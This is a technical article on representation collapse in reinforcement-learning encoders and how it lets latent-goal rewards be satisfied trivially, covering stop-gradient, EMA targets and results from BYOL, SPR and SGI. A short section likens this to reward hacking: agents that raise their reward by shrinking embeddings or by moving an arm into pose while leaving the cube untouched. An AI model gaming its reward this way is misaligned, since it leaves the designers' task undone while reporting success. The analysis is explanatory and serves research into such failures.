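# Representation Collapse and Trivially Satisfied Latent Goals

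## Latent goals and what collapse does to them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A run of steps from start to finish is an episode, and the rule the agent uses to choose its actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Outside games, supplying the reward is often the hard part. For example, to reward a robot for putting a cube in a drawer, an engineer needs code that can find the cube and the drawer in every camera frame.

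A goal image, a picture of the finished task, is easier to obtain. The agent then needs to measure how far its current camera image s is from the goal image g. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because a cube that moves by its own width changes as many of the 21,168 numbers in an 84 × 84 colour image as a cube that moves across the whole table. Researchers therefore train a neural network, the encoder φ, to turn each image into a much shorter vector, called its embedding. The agent's task is then to bring the embedding of its current image, φ(s), to the embedding of the goal image, φ(g), in the space of embeddings, called the latent space. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) did this with an autoencoder, a network that learns embeddings by reconstructing images from them.

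When the encoder is good, distance in the latent space can stand in for distance in the world. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) tests this with a robot arm and 100 image goals. Over 5,561 planning decisions, the latent distance that the model predicted for holding still had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the gripper's true distance from its goal pose (1 would mean the same order throughout, 0 no relation). The relation is loose over the whole range, but latent distance separates good actions from bad ones well when the goal is near. With a goal half a second ahead, only about 0.3% of 441 candidate actions scored better than the demonstrated action.

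The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that learning an embedding and then rewarding closeness in it means learning a reward function. Because this reward comes from the encoder's training and isn't written by hand, it inherits the encoder's faults. The relevant fault is collapse, in which the encoder gives different states nearly the same embedding. Every state is then close to the goal embedding, so the agent appears to have reached the goal wherever it is.

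### Four ways to score a latent goal

The simplest score is the negative distance, −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖. It reaches its maximum, 0, at the goal and gives the agent some signal at every step. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that pursue many goals, lists it as the dense reward. According to *The Laplacian in RL* (2018), a distance reward can speed up learning or hurt it, depending on whether distances in that space reflect how the environment lets the agent move.

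The sparse alternative gives a reward of 1 when ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ < ε and 0 otherwise, for some threshold ε. Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, used it to train simulated robot arms. The hardest task required two arms to plug a 3.5 mm audio jack into its socket. Their method, a form of hindsight relabelling, takes a stored step from an earlier attempt, replaces its goal with a state from a successful demonstration, and gives a reward of 1 if the embedding the agent reached lies within ε of that state's embedding. With a hand-built encoder, the arms completed 79% of insertions, against 18% for the best rival method. The environment's own reward still measured success on the real task at the end of each episode, so a bad threshold could have spoiled the training data but could not have hidden failure at the task. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025), which lacks such a check,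 uses the same threshold reward, calls it common, and lists as a limitation that it leaves open how to tell when an agent has truly achieved a goal.

A third form rewards progress: d(z_t, g) − d(z_{t+1}, g), where z_t is the embedding at step t, g here stands for the goal embedding and d is a distance. The agent earns something when it gets closer and loses it again when it backs away. Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained Atari-playing agents partly on a reward of this shape. (The d in their printed formula is a similarity, largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the sign comes out reversed unless one reads it as a distance.)

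The last form uses no reward. A world model is a predictor that takes an embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding. A planner runs it forward through many candidate action sequences, measures the distance from each predicted final embedding ẑ_H to φ(g), and picks the sequence with the smallest distance. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) samples sequences at random and keeps refining the best ones, while *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) improves the actions by gradient descent. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (Bui, Pippos and Dayoub, 2026) also lets a policy propose eight sequences and uses the distance only to choose among them. When the planner only compares candidates, its choice depends on the order of the distances, not their size.

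### Three kinds of collapse

In complete collapse, the encoder gives all observations nearly the same embedding. The usual cause is a training objective with a trivial solution. An encoder trained only to make the next embedding predictable can reach zero prediction error by mapping every observation to one point (Hu, 2026, *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*), which makes it useless.

Dimensional collapse is partial. The embeddings vary, but only along a few directions of the latent space. To see it one needs the covariance matrix of the embeddings,

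C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

where z₁ to z_N are the embeddings of N observations and z̄ is their mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold how pairs of coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions through the cloud of embeddings, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the cloud along direction j. A round cloud has equal eigenvalues. A cigar-shaped one has a single large eigenvalue, and a flat pancake in a space of 100 dimensions has two large ones and 98 near zero. (Effective rank condenses such a list into one number for how many directions the embeddings use.)

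The eigenvalues also determine how much each direction can affect a latent goal. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, show that direction j adds 2λⱼ on average to the squared distance between two independently drawn embeddings. This is because each embedding has variance λⱼ along that direction, and the variances of two independent quantities add when one is subtracted from the other. If a space has two directions with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 0.01, the first supplies 99.75% of the average squared distance. A decoder could still read out a feature of the goal encoded in the second direction, but the score hardly changes when that feature does.

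Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, found dimensional collapse even in SimCLR, an image method whose loss explicitly pushes the embeddings of different images apart. They trained SimCLR for 100 epochs on the ImageNet photo collection, computed the covariance matrix of its 128-number embeddings, and found that some of the eigenvalues had dropped to zero. Pushing embeddings apart prevents them from all collapsing to a single point, but they can stay apart and still lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

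Slow-feature collapse, in which embeddings differ between episodes but stay nearly constant within each one, is harder to spot. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gives the standard example, in which short videos show a dot moving over background noise that is frozen within each video but differs between videos. An encoder can copy the noise and ignore the dot. The next embedding then equals the present one, so prediction is perfect, even though every coordinate of the embedding has high variance across videos.

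Splitting the covariance matrix C of the pooled data reveals slow-feature collapse, which C as a whole does not. C is the sum of a between-episode part, the spread of the episode averages, and a within-episode part, the spread of embeddings around their own episode's average. Slow-feature collapse leaves the between-episode part intact and shrinks the within-episode part to nearly zero. The within-episode part is the one that matters for a latent goal, since an agent can only move within its current episode. If the goal image comes from the same episode, the distance to the goal is about 0 from the first step. If it comes from an episode with a different background, the distance is large and stays large. In both cases, the score no longer depends on the agent's actions.

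### A corridor with eleven positions

A toy case shows how shrinking an embedding affects each score. An agent moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 10, and its goal is at 10. The encoder outputs one number, φ(x) = c·x, so the latent distance from position x to the goal is c(10 − x). The threshold is ε = 0.5. Only the scale c changes between rows of the table. The variance column is calculated for data in which all positions appear equally often.

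| c | Variance of the embedding | Positions that count as success | Distance reward at position 0 | Progress reward for one step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 only | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 to 10 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.016 | all eleven | −0.4 | 0.04 |

With c = 0.04 the threshold reward is always 1, so the agent succeeds at every step whatever it does, and its success rate stays at 100%. No policy scores better than any other, so there is nothing to learn. The middle row, with c = 0.1, may be more dangerous in practice. An agent that starts at 0 fails at first, then learns to walk to position 6, four positions short of the goal, and collects full reward there. Its success rate climbs like that of any agent that is learning its task.

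When c = 0.04, the distance reward ranges from −0.4 to 0. Anyone used to the −10 from a healthy encoder will mistake −0.4 for near-perfect performance. The best policy is still the same, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change how policies rank. But learning from samples is inexact, and noise or other terms in the reward can easily obscure a signal this small.

The progress reward illustrates this. When the rewards along a path are added up, all the distances cancel except the first and last, so walking the whole corridor earns 10c in total (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Suppose there is also an energy penalty of 0.05 per step, or 0.5 for the whole walk. With c = 1, the walk earns 10, which far exceeds the penalty. With c = 0.04, it earns only 0.4, so the best policy is to stay put. At c = 0, every progress reward is exactly zero. Schwarzer and colleagues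 warn that if all embeddings become one constant vector, all rewards in their own method will be 0, "allowing the task to be trivially solved".

The threshold ε can be adjusted as the embedding changes size. Davchev and colleagues measure the distance between embedded demonstration states m steps apart, with m = 5 or 10 depending on the task, and set ε to the mean of those distances plus some number of standard deviations. In the corridor, with a demonstration that advances one position per step, states five steps apart lie 5c apart. So ε = 5c, and positions 6 to 10 count as success at every scale. Shrinking is then harmless, but the choice of m determines how many wrong positions pass. This fits their report that too large a gap between the states rewards too many false positives, while too small a gap can hurt learning because some states that should earn the reward don't.

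The remedy works only if someone recomputes ε whenever the encoder changes. Under exact collapse, ε becomes 0. No distance is smaller than 0, so the agent goes from always succeeding to never succeeding. The remedy also doesn't help when the representation has lost a direction, because it rescales all directions together.

### Why a planner holds out longer

The value of c does not at first affect a planner that only ranks outcomes. If one action sequence ends at position 8 and another ends at 9, their latent distances to the goal are 2c and c, so the planner picks the second for any c above zero.

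Prediction error breaks this. Suppose each predicted embedding may be off by up to 0.03. With c = 0.1, the worst case puts the sequence that ends at 8 at a distance of 0.17 and the one that ends at 9 at 0.13, which is still the right order. With c = 0.04, the worst-case distances are 0.05 and 0.07, so the planner picks the wrong sequence. It can still tell position 7 from position 9, but it can no longer reliably rank neighbouring outcomes.

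The assumption that carries the argument is that the error stays at 0.03 while the embedding shrinks. A theorem by Hu and colleagues makes the dependence explicit. It bounds how much worse the chosen sequence can be than the best candidate, measured in true squared distance from the goal, and the part of the bound due to prediction error is

(2·s_q / s_z) · (2·C_z·e + e²).

Here e is the largest prediction error among the candidates, and C_z is the largest latent distance from a true final state to the goal. Across the candidates, s_z is the standard deviation of the squared latent distances, and s_q is that of the squared true distances. Scaling the embedding by c < 1 scales C_z by c and s_z by c², because s_z is computed from squared distances. If e also scales by c, the factors of c cancel and the planner performs no worse. If e has a floor above zero, the bound grows at least as fast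 as 1/c.

Prediction error should therefore be judged relative to the spread of the embeddings. Hu and colleagues measured this ratio for LeWorldModel, a world model whose training includes a guard against collapse. On Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the squared error was 0.035 times the average squared distance between random final embeddings. The planner's ranking of candidates agreed well with the ranking by their true final embeddings (Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was 0.73). On PointMaze, a maze task, the ratio was 2.4 and the rankings showed essentially no agreement (τ was −0.003). Neither model had collapsed, so these results are evidence about the ratio, not about collapse itself. Despite the poor ranking, the planner still reached about 81% of its goals in the maze, probably because it executes only the first actions of each plan and then plans again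 from where it is, which gives it many chances to correct a bad choice.

Losing a coordinate, however, can remove part of the goal from the latent distance. Suppose the corridor agent also needs a key, so the goal is to be at position 10 with the key. The encoder outputs two numbers, (x, b·k), where k is 1 with the key and 0 without. If b = 0, arriving without the key gives the same latent distance as arriving with it. Neither a perfect predictor nor a larger scale fixes this. A small nonzero b can also cause failures. With b = 0.3, being at position 10 without the key gives a latent distance of 0.3, while being one position short with the key gives a distance of 1. The planner therefore ranks the first state above the second, and a threshold of 0.5 counts the first as a success.

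In a real case from Bui and colleagues, the goal image shows a cube in a drawer and the robot arm in a certain pose. One candidate action sequence grasps the cube, while another leaves the cube alone and moves the arm into the pose from the image. The second has the smaller latent distance to the goal because the arm contributes more to that distance than the cube does.

This embedding had not collapsed either. It came from a model whose training pushes the embeddings towards similar variance in every direction, which does not guarantee that the directions that matter for the task carry enough weight. Hu and colleagues measured the same problem on a cube-moving task, where the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's latent distances and true differences in task state was 0.00, although a separate decoder could recover most of that state from the embedding. Hu tested three common safeguards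 against collapse in a simulation where a hard push permanently tips a cup over. With the goal forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52% of trials, mostly because of irreversible events such as tipping. Preventing collapse is necessary but not sufficient for a latent goal to be meaningful.

### A flaw that no policy has to find

In reward hacking, a related problem in AI safety, an agent finds behaviour that scores highly under its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The reward function is usually fixed, and its flaw lies in a small region of the state space. The policy reaches that region because training pushes it towards high reward, whereas a weak or random policy would mostly miss it.

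Collapse can happen without any search for reward, even before a policy exists, because training the encoder to lower its own loss can flatten the reward as a by-product. In the corridor with c = 0.04, an agent gets full reward whether it acts at random or never moves. An easy test is therefore to compare a motionless agent with a trained one. If the motionless agent scores as well on goals it has plainly not reached, the embedding is at fault, and neither a weaker optimiser nor a more cautious policy will fix it.

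When partial collapse leaves the encoder with information about the arm but almost none about the cube, the reward still varies. A policy or planner that pursues this reward will move the arm into place and leave the cube on the table. The encoder's training creates the gap between the reward and the task, and ordinary optimisation then pushes the agent to exploit it, more strongly when the optimiser is better.

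## Self-prediction and the stop-gradient

Many agents learn their encoder by self-prediction. A predictor P takes the embedding of the current state and the action, and training adjusts both networks so that its output matches the embedding of the next state. The loss is

L = E‖P(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²,

where E denotes the average over recorded transitions. The loss requires no reward, no labels and no reconstruction of pixels, but complete collapse is a perfect solution to it. If φ(s) = c for every state, and P outputs c for every input, the prediction always equals the target and the loss is zero.

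Training moves towards such a solution, and the corridor with φ(x) = c·x shows why. Suppose the agent tries to step right from each of positions 0 to 9, and one time in ten it slips and stays where it is. The best prediction of the next embedding is c(x + 0.9), which is off by 0.1c after a successful step and by 0.9c after a slip, so the average squared error is 0.09c². No predictor can do better at a given c, but shrinking c reduces the error, so gradient descent shrinks it. By c = 0.04, where all eleven positions pass the success threshold of 0.5, the loss is 625 times smaller than at c = 1.

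Value learning also uses the network's own output as part of the training target, but it doesn't have this flaw. A value function V estimates the total future reward from each state, and temporal-difference learning trains V(s_t) towards r_t + γV(s_{t+1}), where r_t is the observed reward and γ discounts later rewards. A constant V = v fits only if every reward equals (1 − γ)v, so any variation in the reward rules it out. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, identify the lack of a reward term in self-prediction as its key difference from value learning. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, conclude that self-prediction needs a second condition, such as predicting the reward, to exclude constant encoders.

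### Holding the target still

In the corridor, c affects the loss through both the prediction and the target, but only the target's effect pulls c towards zero. Raising c while the predictor stays fixed changes each prediction in proportion to x. The errors are unrelated to x, so to first order this doesn't change the average loss. Raising c also moves the embeddings of "slipped" and "did not slip" further apart, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The stop-gradient removes this second effect from the gradient. The encoder still computes the target φ(s_{t+1}), but the target is treated as a constant when the loss is differentiated.

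The technique comes from methods for learning image embeddings. In 2020 Grill and colleagues introduced BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which takes two views of an image, such as two different crops, and predicts the embedding of one from the other. BYOL keeps an online encoder with weights θ and a target encoder with weights ξ. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, write out the procedure, which amounts to repeating four steps:

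1. Encode one view with the online encoder and pass the result through the predictor.
2. Encode the other view with the target encoder.
3. Adjust θ and the predictor's weights to bring the prediction closer to the target embedding, keeping ξ fixed.
4. Replace ξ with αξ + (1 − α)θ.

The last step makes ξ an exponential moving average (EMA) of past values of θ. BYOL raises α from 0.996 to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target takes about 170 steps to absorb half of a change in the online encoder. SimSiam (Chen and He, 2021) sets α to 0, so its target comes from the current encoder, and only the stop-gradient and the predictor make the two branches differ.

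Chen and He's ablation experiments, as summarised in *Barlow Twins* (2021), showed that the moving average was unnecessary, while the stop-gradient and the predictor were both crucial. Chen and He suggested that the stop-gradient amounts to alternating between fitting the network to fixed targets and recomputing those targets. According to *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022), they acknowledged that this doesn't fully explain why collapse doesn't occur. A constant encoder still has zero loss and zero gradient under either method, so training that reaches one stays there.

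SPR (Self-Predictive Representations) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Its predictor takes the agent's actions as input and predicts the embeddings of future Atari frames, with an EMA encoder supplying the targets. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) compares several kinds of target and reports that, with data augmentation (random changes to the images), performance was best without EMA smoothing. One explanation the paper offers is that a slow target delays early learning, while the agent is still collecting its limited experience. SPR also trains its encoder on reward, so its success at Atari doesn't show that self-prediction alone avoids collapse. SPR did collapse when it was pretrained on Atari without reward.

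### Why the spread is preserved in a linear model

Tang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a stop-gradient keeps the features of an embedding from merging. A feature here is one coordinate of the embedding across all states. The embeddings form a matrix Φ with a row for each of the n states and a column for each of the k features. Because the policy is fixed, the predictor doesn't need the action as an input and can be a k × k matrix P.

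The rows of A = ΦP are the predictions from each state. Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to A, with the targets held constant. G measures the remaining error, weighted by how often each state occurs. The proof assumes that P is optimal for the current Φ at every moment, so the derivative of the loss with respect to P is zero:

ΦᵀG = 0.

The encoder moves down its own gradient. Because of the stop-gradient, this includes only the path through the prediction:

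dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.

Multiplying by Φᵀ and using the condition on P gives

Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0.

By the product rule, the derivative of ΦᵀΦ is this quantity plus its transpose, so it is also zero. ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes.

Training keeps ΦᵀΦ fixed. Its diagonal contains the squared lengths of the features, and its other entries determine the angles between them, so training can only rotate the features together. The optimal predictor has already removed every error that a linear combination of the features could explain, so the remaining error is perpendicular to all of them. The encoder moves only along that error. A gradient through the target would add a term to dΦ/dt that need not be perpendicular to the features, and the argument would fail.

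Ni and colleagues extend the result to predictors that take actions as input, encoders that read a history of observations, and EMA targets. They also point out that an encoder that starts at full rank, meaning no feature is a linear combination of the others, stays at full rank.

The rotation can also make the features more informative. If a step from state A to state B is as likely as one from B to A, all states occur equally often in the data, and the features start perpendicular with equal length, training moves them towards the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which carry the most information about what happens in one step. Training can stall before reaching them. With one feature and two states, where each step usually leads to the other state, some starting points lead to an embedding for which the best predictor is zero, so the encoder receives no gradient and stops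 changing.

### What happens outside the ideal conditions

Tang and colleagues tested the conditions on 100 random 20-state environments, using two features that started perpendicular. They measured the cosine similarity between the features, whose absolute value is 0 for perpendicular features and 1 for parallel ones. It stayed near 0 with the stop-gradient and an optimal predictor. It rose when they removed the stop-gradient, and also when they kept it but added random noise to the predictor. Larger learning rates raised it too, a case the proof doesn't cover because it assumes infinitely small steps. An EMA target made little difference to how well the features captured the transitions, as long as the target kept updating.

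Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison on mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, and on load-unload, where the agent cannot see the full state. Across 100 random seeds, the similarity was several orders of magnitude smaller with a stop-gradient or EMA target than with a target that passed gradients back.

They also trained nonlinear encoders together with a policy. On four simulated robot tasks, the embeddings had 50 dimensions and started at full rank. When gradients flowed through the target, the rank fell sharply and the agents earned less reward. Rank loss was worse on tasks with larger observations. Rank fell less with stop-gradient and EMA targets.

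The two safeguards had different effects on 20 grid-world tasks in which the agent sees only nearby squares and receives reward only for success. EMA targets preserved the rank of the embeddings. Plain stop-gradient targets lost some of it, though less than targets that passed gradients. The theorem does not explain this difference. An agent trained without self-prediction also lost rank, so part of the loss may come from learning with so little reward.

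The theorem's assumptions rarely hold in practice. Real encoders are nonlinear, learning rates are finite, and gradient descent only approximates the best predictor. The policy also changes as the agent learns, which changes the transitions, so the predictor is out of date until it adapts. Even when every assumption holds, training only preserves the initial spread. If one feature starts a hundred times shorter than the others, it stays that way and contributes almost nothing to the latent distance.

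### A constant feature satisfies the theorem

The theorem has a further gap for latent goals, because it allows the encoder to learn a feature with the same nonzero value in every state. Such a feature has positive length in ΦᵀΦ, which uses the raw feature values, but no variance in the covariance matrix C, which subtracts their mean.

A two-state example from Tang and colleagues shows the consequence, although they use it to discuss where training stops and don't apply it to goals. At each step the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Suppose a single feature initially embeds the two states as 1 and 0, so the latent distance between them is 1. Training rotates the feature until both embeddings equal about 0.71. The sum of their squares stays at 1, as the theorem requires, but the latent distance falls to 0. If one state is the goal, the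 agent appears to have reached it in either state.

The probabilities of moving from any state to all possible next states sum to 1, so a constant feature is always perfectly predictable and is an eigenvector of the transition matrix with the largest possible eigenvalue. With 50 features, making one constant loses little information, because the others can still tell states apart. The example matters mainly for very small latent spaces, but it also shows that a stable ΦᵀΦ does not prove that distances between states are preserved.

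### When embeddings grow or shrink

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the predictor isn't optimal in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the embedding of one part or view of the data from another. It examines whether training makes small embeddings grow or shrink further near the collapsed solution, where all embeddings are close to zero.

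The simplest case has one feature, an encoder weight w and a predictor weight p. Let a be the variance of the input and c the covariance between the input and what the encoder must predict, for instance the current and next positions. If the target uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient, gradient descent gives

dw/dt = (pc − p²a)w.

The drive term, pc, makes the embedding grow, and the decay term, p²a, makes it shrink. The embedding grows when their ratio, μ = c/(pa), is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. With a = c = 1, a predictor weight of 0.5 gives μ = 2 and growth at a rate of 0.25, while a weight of 2 gives μ = 0.5 and shrinkage at a rate of 2. The optimal predictor, p = c/a, gives μ = 1 and no change, consistent with the theorem of Tang and colleagues.

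The formula also shows why a noisy predictor is harmful in this simple case. Zero-mean noise raises the average of p² without changing the average of p, so it increases the decay but not the drive.

With many features, the same ratio applies separately to each direction, provided the data and the predictor share suitable axes. The number of directions with μ > 1 then limits how many dimensions the embedding can gain as it leaves the collapsed state. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this in 810 training runs on three tabular datasets. The predicted number correlated with the effective rank of the trained embeddings at 0.91, 0.91 and 0.62. Initialising the predictor with larger weights lowered both rank and accuracy, as the formula implies.

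In this analysis, an EMA target changes how fast a direction grows or shrinks but not whether it grows or shrinks, as long as the drive has no oscillating component. This seems to conflict with the grid-world results, where EMA targets kept rank and plain stop-gradient targets did not, but the analysis covers only linear encoders near collapse, not a network that starts far from collapse and also learns from reward. A slow target may help such a network by giving the predictor time to stay close to its optimum, but neither paper tests this.

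### Data that no encoder can fit

Slips cause the collapse in the corridor. If every step succeeded, the best predictor would have zero error at any scale c, so shrinking c would not reduce the loss. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, find a similar cause in a model of classification. Each sample and each class label has its own freely trainable embedding. The loss pulls every sample towards its label, and if nothing else is added to the model, the classes stay apart.

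They then let a fraction r of the samples belong to all classes at once. These samples settle at the average v̄ of the label embeddings. At equilibrium each label embedding v_i is the average of its samples:

v_i = (1 − r)v_i + r·v̄.

For any r above zero, this forces v_i = v̄, so all classes end at one point. Ordinary samples settle near their labels at some rate γ, while the classes drift together at a rate of about γr. With r = 0.05, collapse is twenty times slower than fitting. This could explain why Yao and colleagues, training on two image datasets without a stop-gradient, saw accuracy rise quickly and later fall, even on the training images. They would have missed the collapse if they had stopped training early.

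Adding a linear projection W as the predictor does not prevent collapse by itself, because the collapsed state remains the only equilibrium. Adding a stop-gradient as well creates other equilibria. The labels still coincide along directions where W² has eigenvalue 1, but they can stay apart along directions where the eigenvalue is 1 − r, provided they average to zero there. Complete collapse is then avoidable, but the embedding may still collapse along some directions.

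On handwritten digits, the smallest distance between two labels levelled off above zero with a stop-gradient and kept falling without one. That comparison used a single run of 200 epochs, and Yao and colleagues warn that random variation can still cause occasional collapse, especially in longer training. Their model also leaves out actions and changing policies. It is relevant to control because the same mechanism applies there, where slips, sensor noise and hidden state create transitions that no encoder can predict exactly.

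### Training without an objective

Gradient descent normally lowers some function, and a lower value means progress. Stop-gradient and EMA training have no such function in general. "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL) conjectures this for its own method, and Ponce and colleagues prove it for squared error with weight decay (a steady pull on all weights towards zero).

The proof uses the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. If the updates were the gradient of such a function, the effect of a predictor weight on an encoder weight's update would equal the effect of the encoder weight on the predictor weight's update. The stop-gradient removes part of the encoder's update, which makes the two effects differ for almost all data.

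Ponce and colleagues also show that if training does converge, it generally doesn't end at the zero-loss collapsed solution. In the linear case, descending the full loss always leads to collapse, whereas the stop-gradient and EMA procedures generally have stable solutions away from it. Training isn't guaranteed to reach one of them, because zero is also a resting point in that case. In 10,000 simulations with a single input number and random starting points, EMA training avoided collapsing to zero 92.8% of the time and plain stop-gradient training 82.0%.

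In a larger experiment, neither the plain stop-gradient nor EMA converged when used to train a video encoder for 300,000 steps. The loss was lowest early in training, while accuracy at recognising actions was still improving. Later, accuracy fell with the plain stop-gradient and levelled off with EMA.

The loss can also mislead in the other direction, because a collapsed encoder can have the lower loss. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared two predictors on two tabular datasets, in configurations that the theory did not place in the collapse-prone range. With the standard predictor, the final loss rounded to 0.000, but the effective rank was only 4.2 and accuracy was 28.2%. With a predictor that starts close to the identity, and so initially passes embeddings through almost unchanged, the final loss was 0.457, the effective rank 12.5 and accuracy 43.3%.

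## Training the encoder with the goal reward or the policy

Some agents train their encoder φ on the goal reward or on the loss that trains their policy. Training can then reduce the squared latent distance D = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖² in two ways. It can change the policy so that the agent moves to a state whose embedding is closer to φ(g), or it can change φ so that the embeddings of s and g move closer together. Both raise the reward, but only the first brings the agent nearer to its goal.

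If the encoder is φ(x) = w·x and the agent stands one unit from its goal, then D = w², and its derivative with respect to w is 2w. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent subtracts 0.02w, which multiplies w by 0.98. After 100 steps, w is 0.13 of its starting value. If w started at 1, D has fallen from 1 to 0.018, although the agent has not moved. In the corridor with eleven positions and a success threshold of 0.5, positions 7 to 10 would now count as the goal, and after 149 steps all eleven would.

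A smaller w also weakens the gradient that moves the agent toward the goal. If d is the agent's distance from the goal, then D = w²d², and the derivative with respect to d is 2w²d. For the same d, this derivative at w = 0.13 is less than 2% of its value at w = 1. Suppose gradient descent adjusts w and d together, with the same very small learning rate. Then w² and d² fall at the same speed, so their difference stays constant. Starting from w = 1 and d = 10, D reaches zero when w is 0 and d is √99, or about 9.95. The agent has moved only 0.05 units, and nearly all of the fall in D comes from the encoder shrinking w. Real training adjusts the policy's weights rather than the agent's position, but the two gradients compete in the same way.

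### When the reward's gradient reaches the encoder

Whether φ receives this gradient depends on how the learning algorithm uses the reward. A basic policy gradient method runs the agent, records the total reward R and changes the policy π in the direction R·∇log π(a|s), which makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The method never differentiates R, so R can be a game score as well as a distance. Q-learning estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) that follows action a in state s. It doesn't differentiate the reward either, because it treats the reward as part of a fixed target.

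In backpropagation through imagined rollouts, the policy picks actions, a world model predicts the embeddings that follow, and training differentiates the final distance ‖ẑ_H − φ(g)‖² through the whole sequence. The gradients reach the world model and the encoder as well as the policy. An optimiser that updates all three can reduce this distance through better actions, a world model that wrongly predicts reaching the goal, or smaller embeddings. The remedy is to use this loss to update only the policy. Likewise, a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent, as H-JEPA's does, cannot shrink the latent space if it changes only the actions.

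A differentiable reward is not dangerous in itself. *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) differentiates the reward with respect to the goal to teach the Q-function how its estimates should change when the goal does. The environment supplies the goals as coordinates, so there is no encoder that could reduce the distance by shrinking its outputs. *Echo* (2026) passes gradients from a value estimate into an image encoder. The estimate comes from a network whose inputs are the simulator's true state and the chosen action, so changing the encoder can raise the estimate only by changing the action.

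Even when the reward is just a number, a policy gradient reshapes φ if the policy takes φ(s) as input. This gradient doesn't pull embeddings towards the goal, but it doesn't keep them apart either. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compact embedding that allows a perfect policy has two points, one for "accept" and one for "reject". In the corridor, stepping right is correct everywhere short of the goal, so a perfect policy can use an encoder that merges positions 0 to 9. A latent-distance reward computed with that encoder would stay flat until the last step.

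### Pretraining on a reward that the encoder supplies

The best evidence on this problem comes from SGI, the pretraining method of Schwarzer and colleagues. It trains one image encoder on recorded Atari play, without game scores, using the sum of three losses. S is the self-prediction loss from SPR, which uses a slowly updated target encoder. G trains a Q-function to reach goals in the latent space. I is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the model to predict an action from the embeddings before and after it.

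To make a goal, SGI takes the target encoder's embedding of a state up to 50 steps ahead and mixes in random noise, with a weight of up to one half. With probability 0.2, it then swaps the goal for one from another sequence, so that some goals are hard to reach. The progress reward is the rise in exp(2·cos − 2) from one step to the next, where cos is the cosine of the angle between an embedding and the goal. The cosine ignores length, so shrinking all embeddings would not affect this reward, but making them all point the same way would reduce it. If no two embeddings had a cosine below 0.99, the total reward for reaching a noise-free goal would be at most 0.02, compared with 0.86 for a trajectory whose first embedding is at a right angle to the goal.

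Schwarzer and colleagues pretrained an encoder for each of 26 games on three million recorded steps, then trained it on the real game for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human. The interquartile mean in the table averages the middle half of all runs.

| Pretraining losses | Median score | Interquartile mean (95% interval) | Signs of collapse |
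|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.242 (0.212–0.274) | – |
| S | 0.009 | 0.007 (0.002–0.011) | yes |
| G | 0.060 | 0.060 (0.048–0.072) | yes |
| S + G | 0.029 | 0.032 (0.027–0.039) | yes |
| I | 0.411 | 0.435 (0.404–0.470) | no |
| G + I | 0.512 | 0.521 (0.486–0.558) | no |
| S + I | 0.629 | 0.522 (0.488–0.559) | no |
| S + G + I | 0.679 | 0.567 (0.524–0.612) | no |

The last column is based on the average cosine similarity between embeddings of different states, which Schwarzer and colleagues tracked during pretraining. The embeddings collapsed to some extent in every version without inverse dynamics and in none of the versions with it. Adding self-prediction always moved the embeddings closer to collapse, even when inverse dynamics was also used.

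However, the full method scored better than I alone, G + I and a contrastive method called ATC, even though all three produced more diverse embeddings. Cosine similarity can therefore indicate that an encoder has collapsed, but it is a poor way to rank encoders that have not collapsed.

All three collapsed versions did far worse than no pretraining. Part of the reason may be that Schwarzer and colleagues cut the learning rate of pretrained encoders a hundredfold for the real game. The low rate protects a good encoder, but it also leaves a collapsed one little chance to recover. The intervals in the table reflect ten training runs per game that all start from the same pretrained encoder, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

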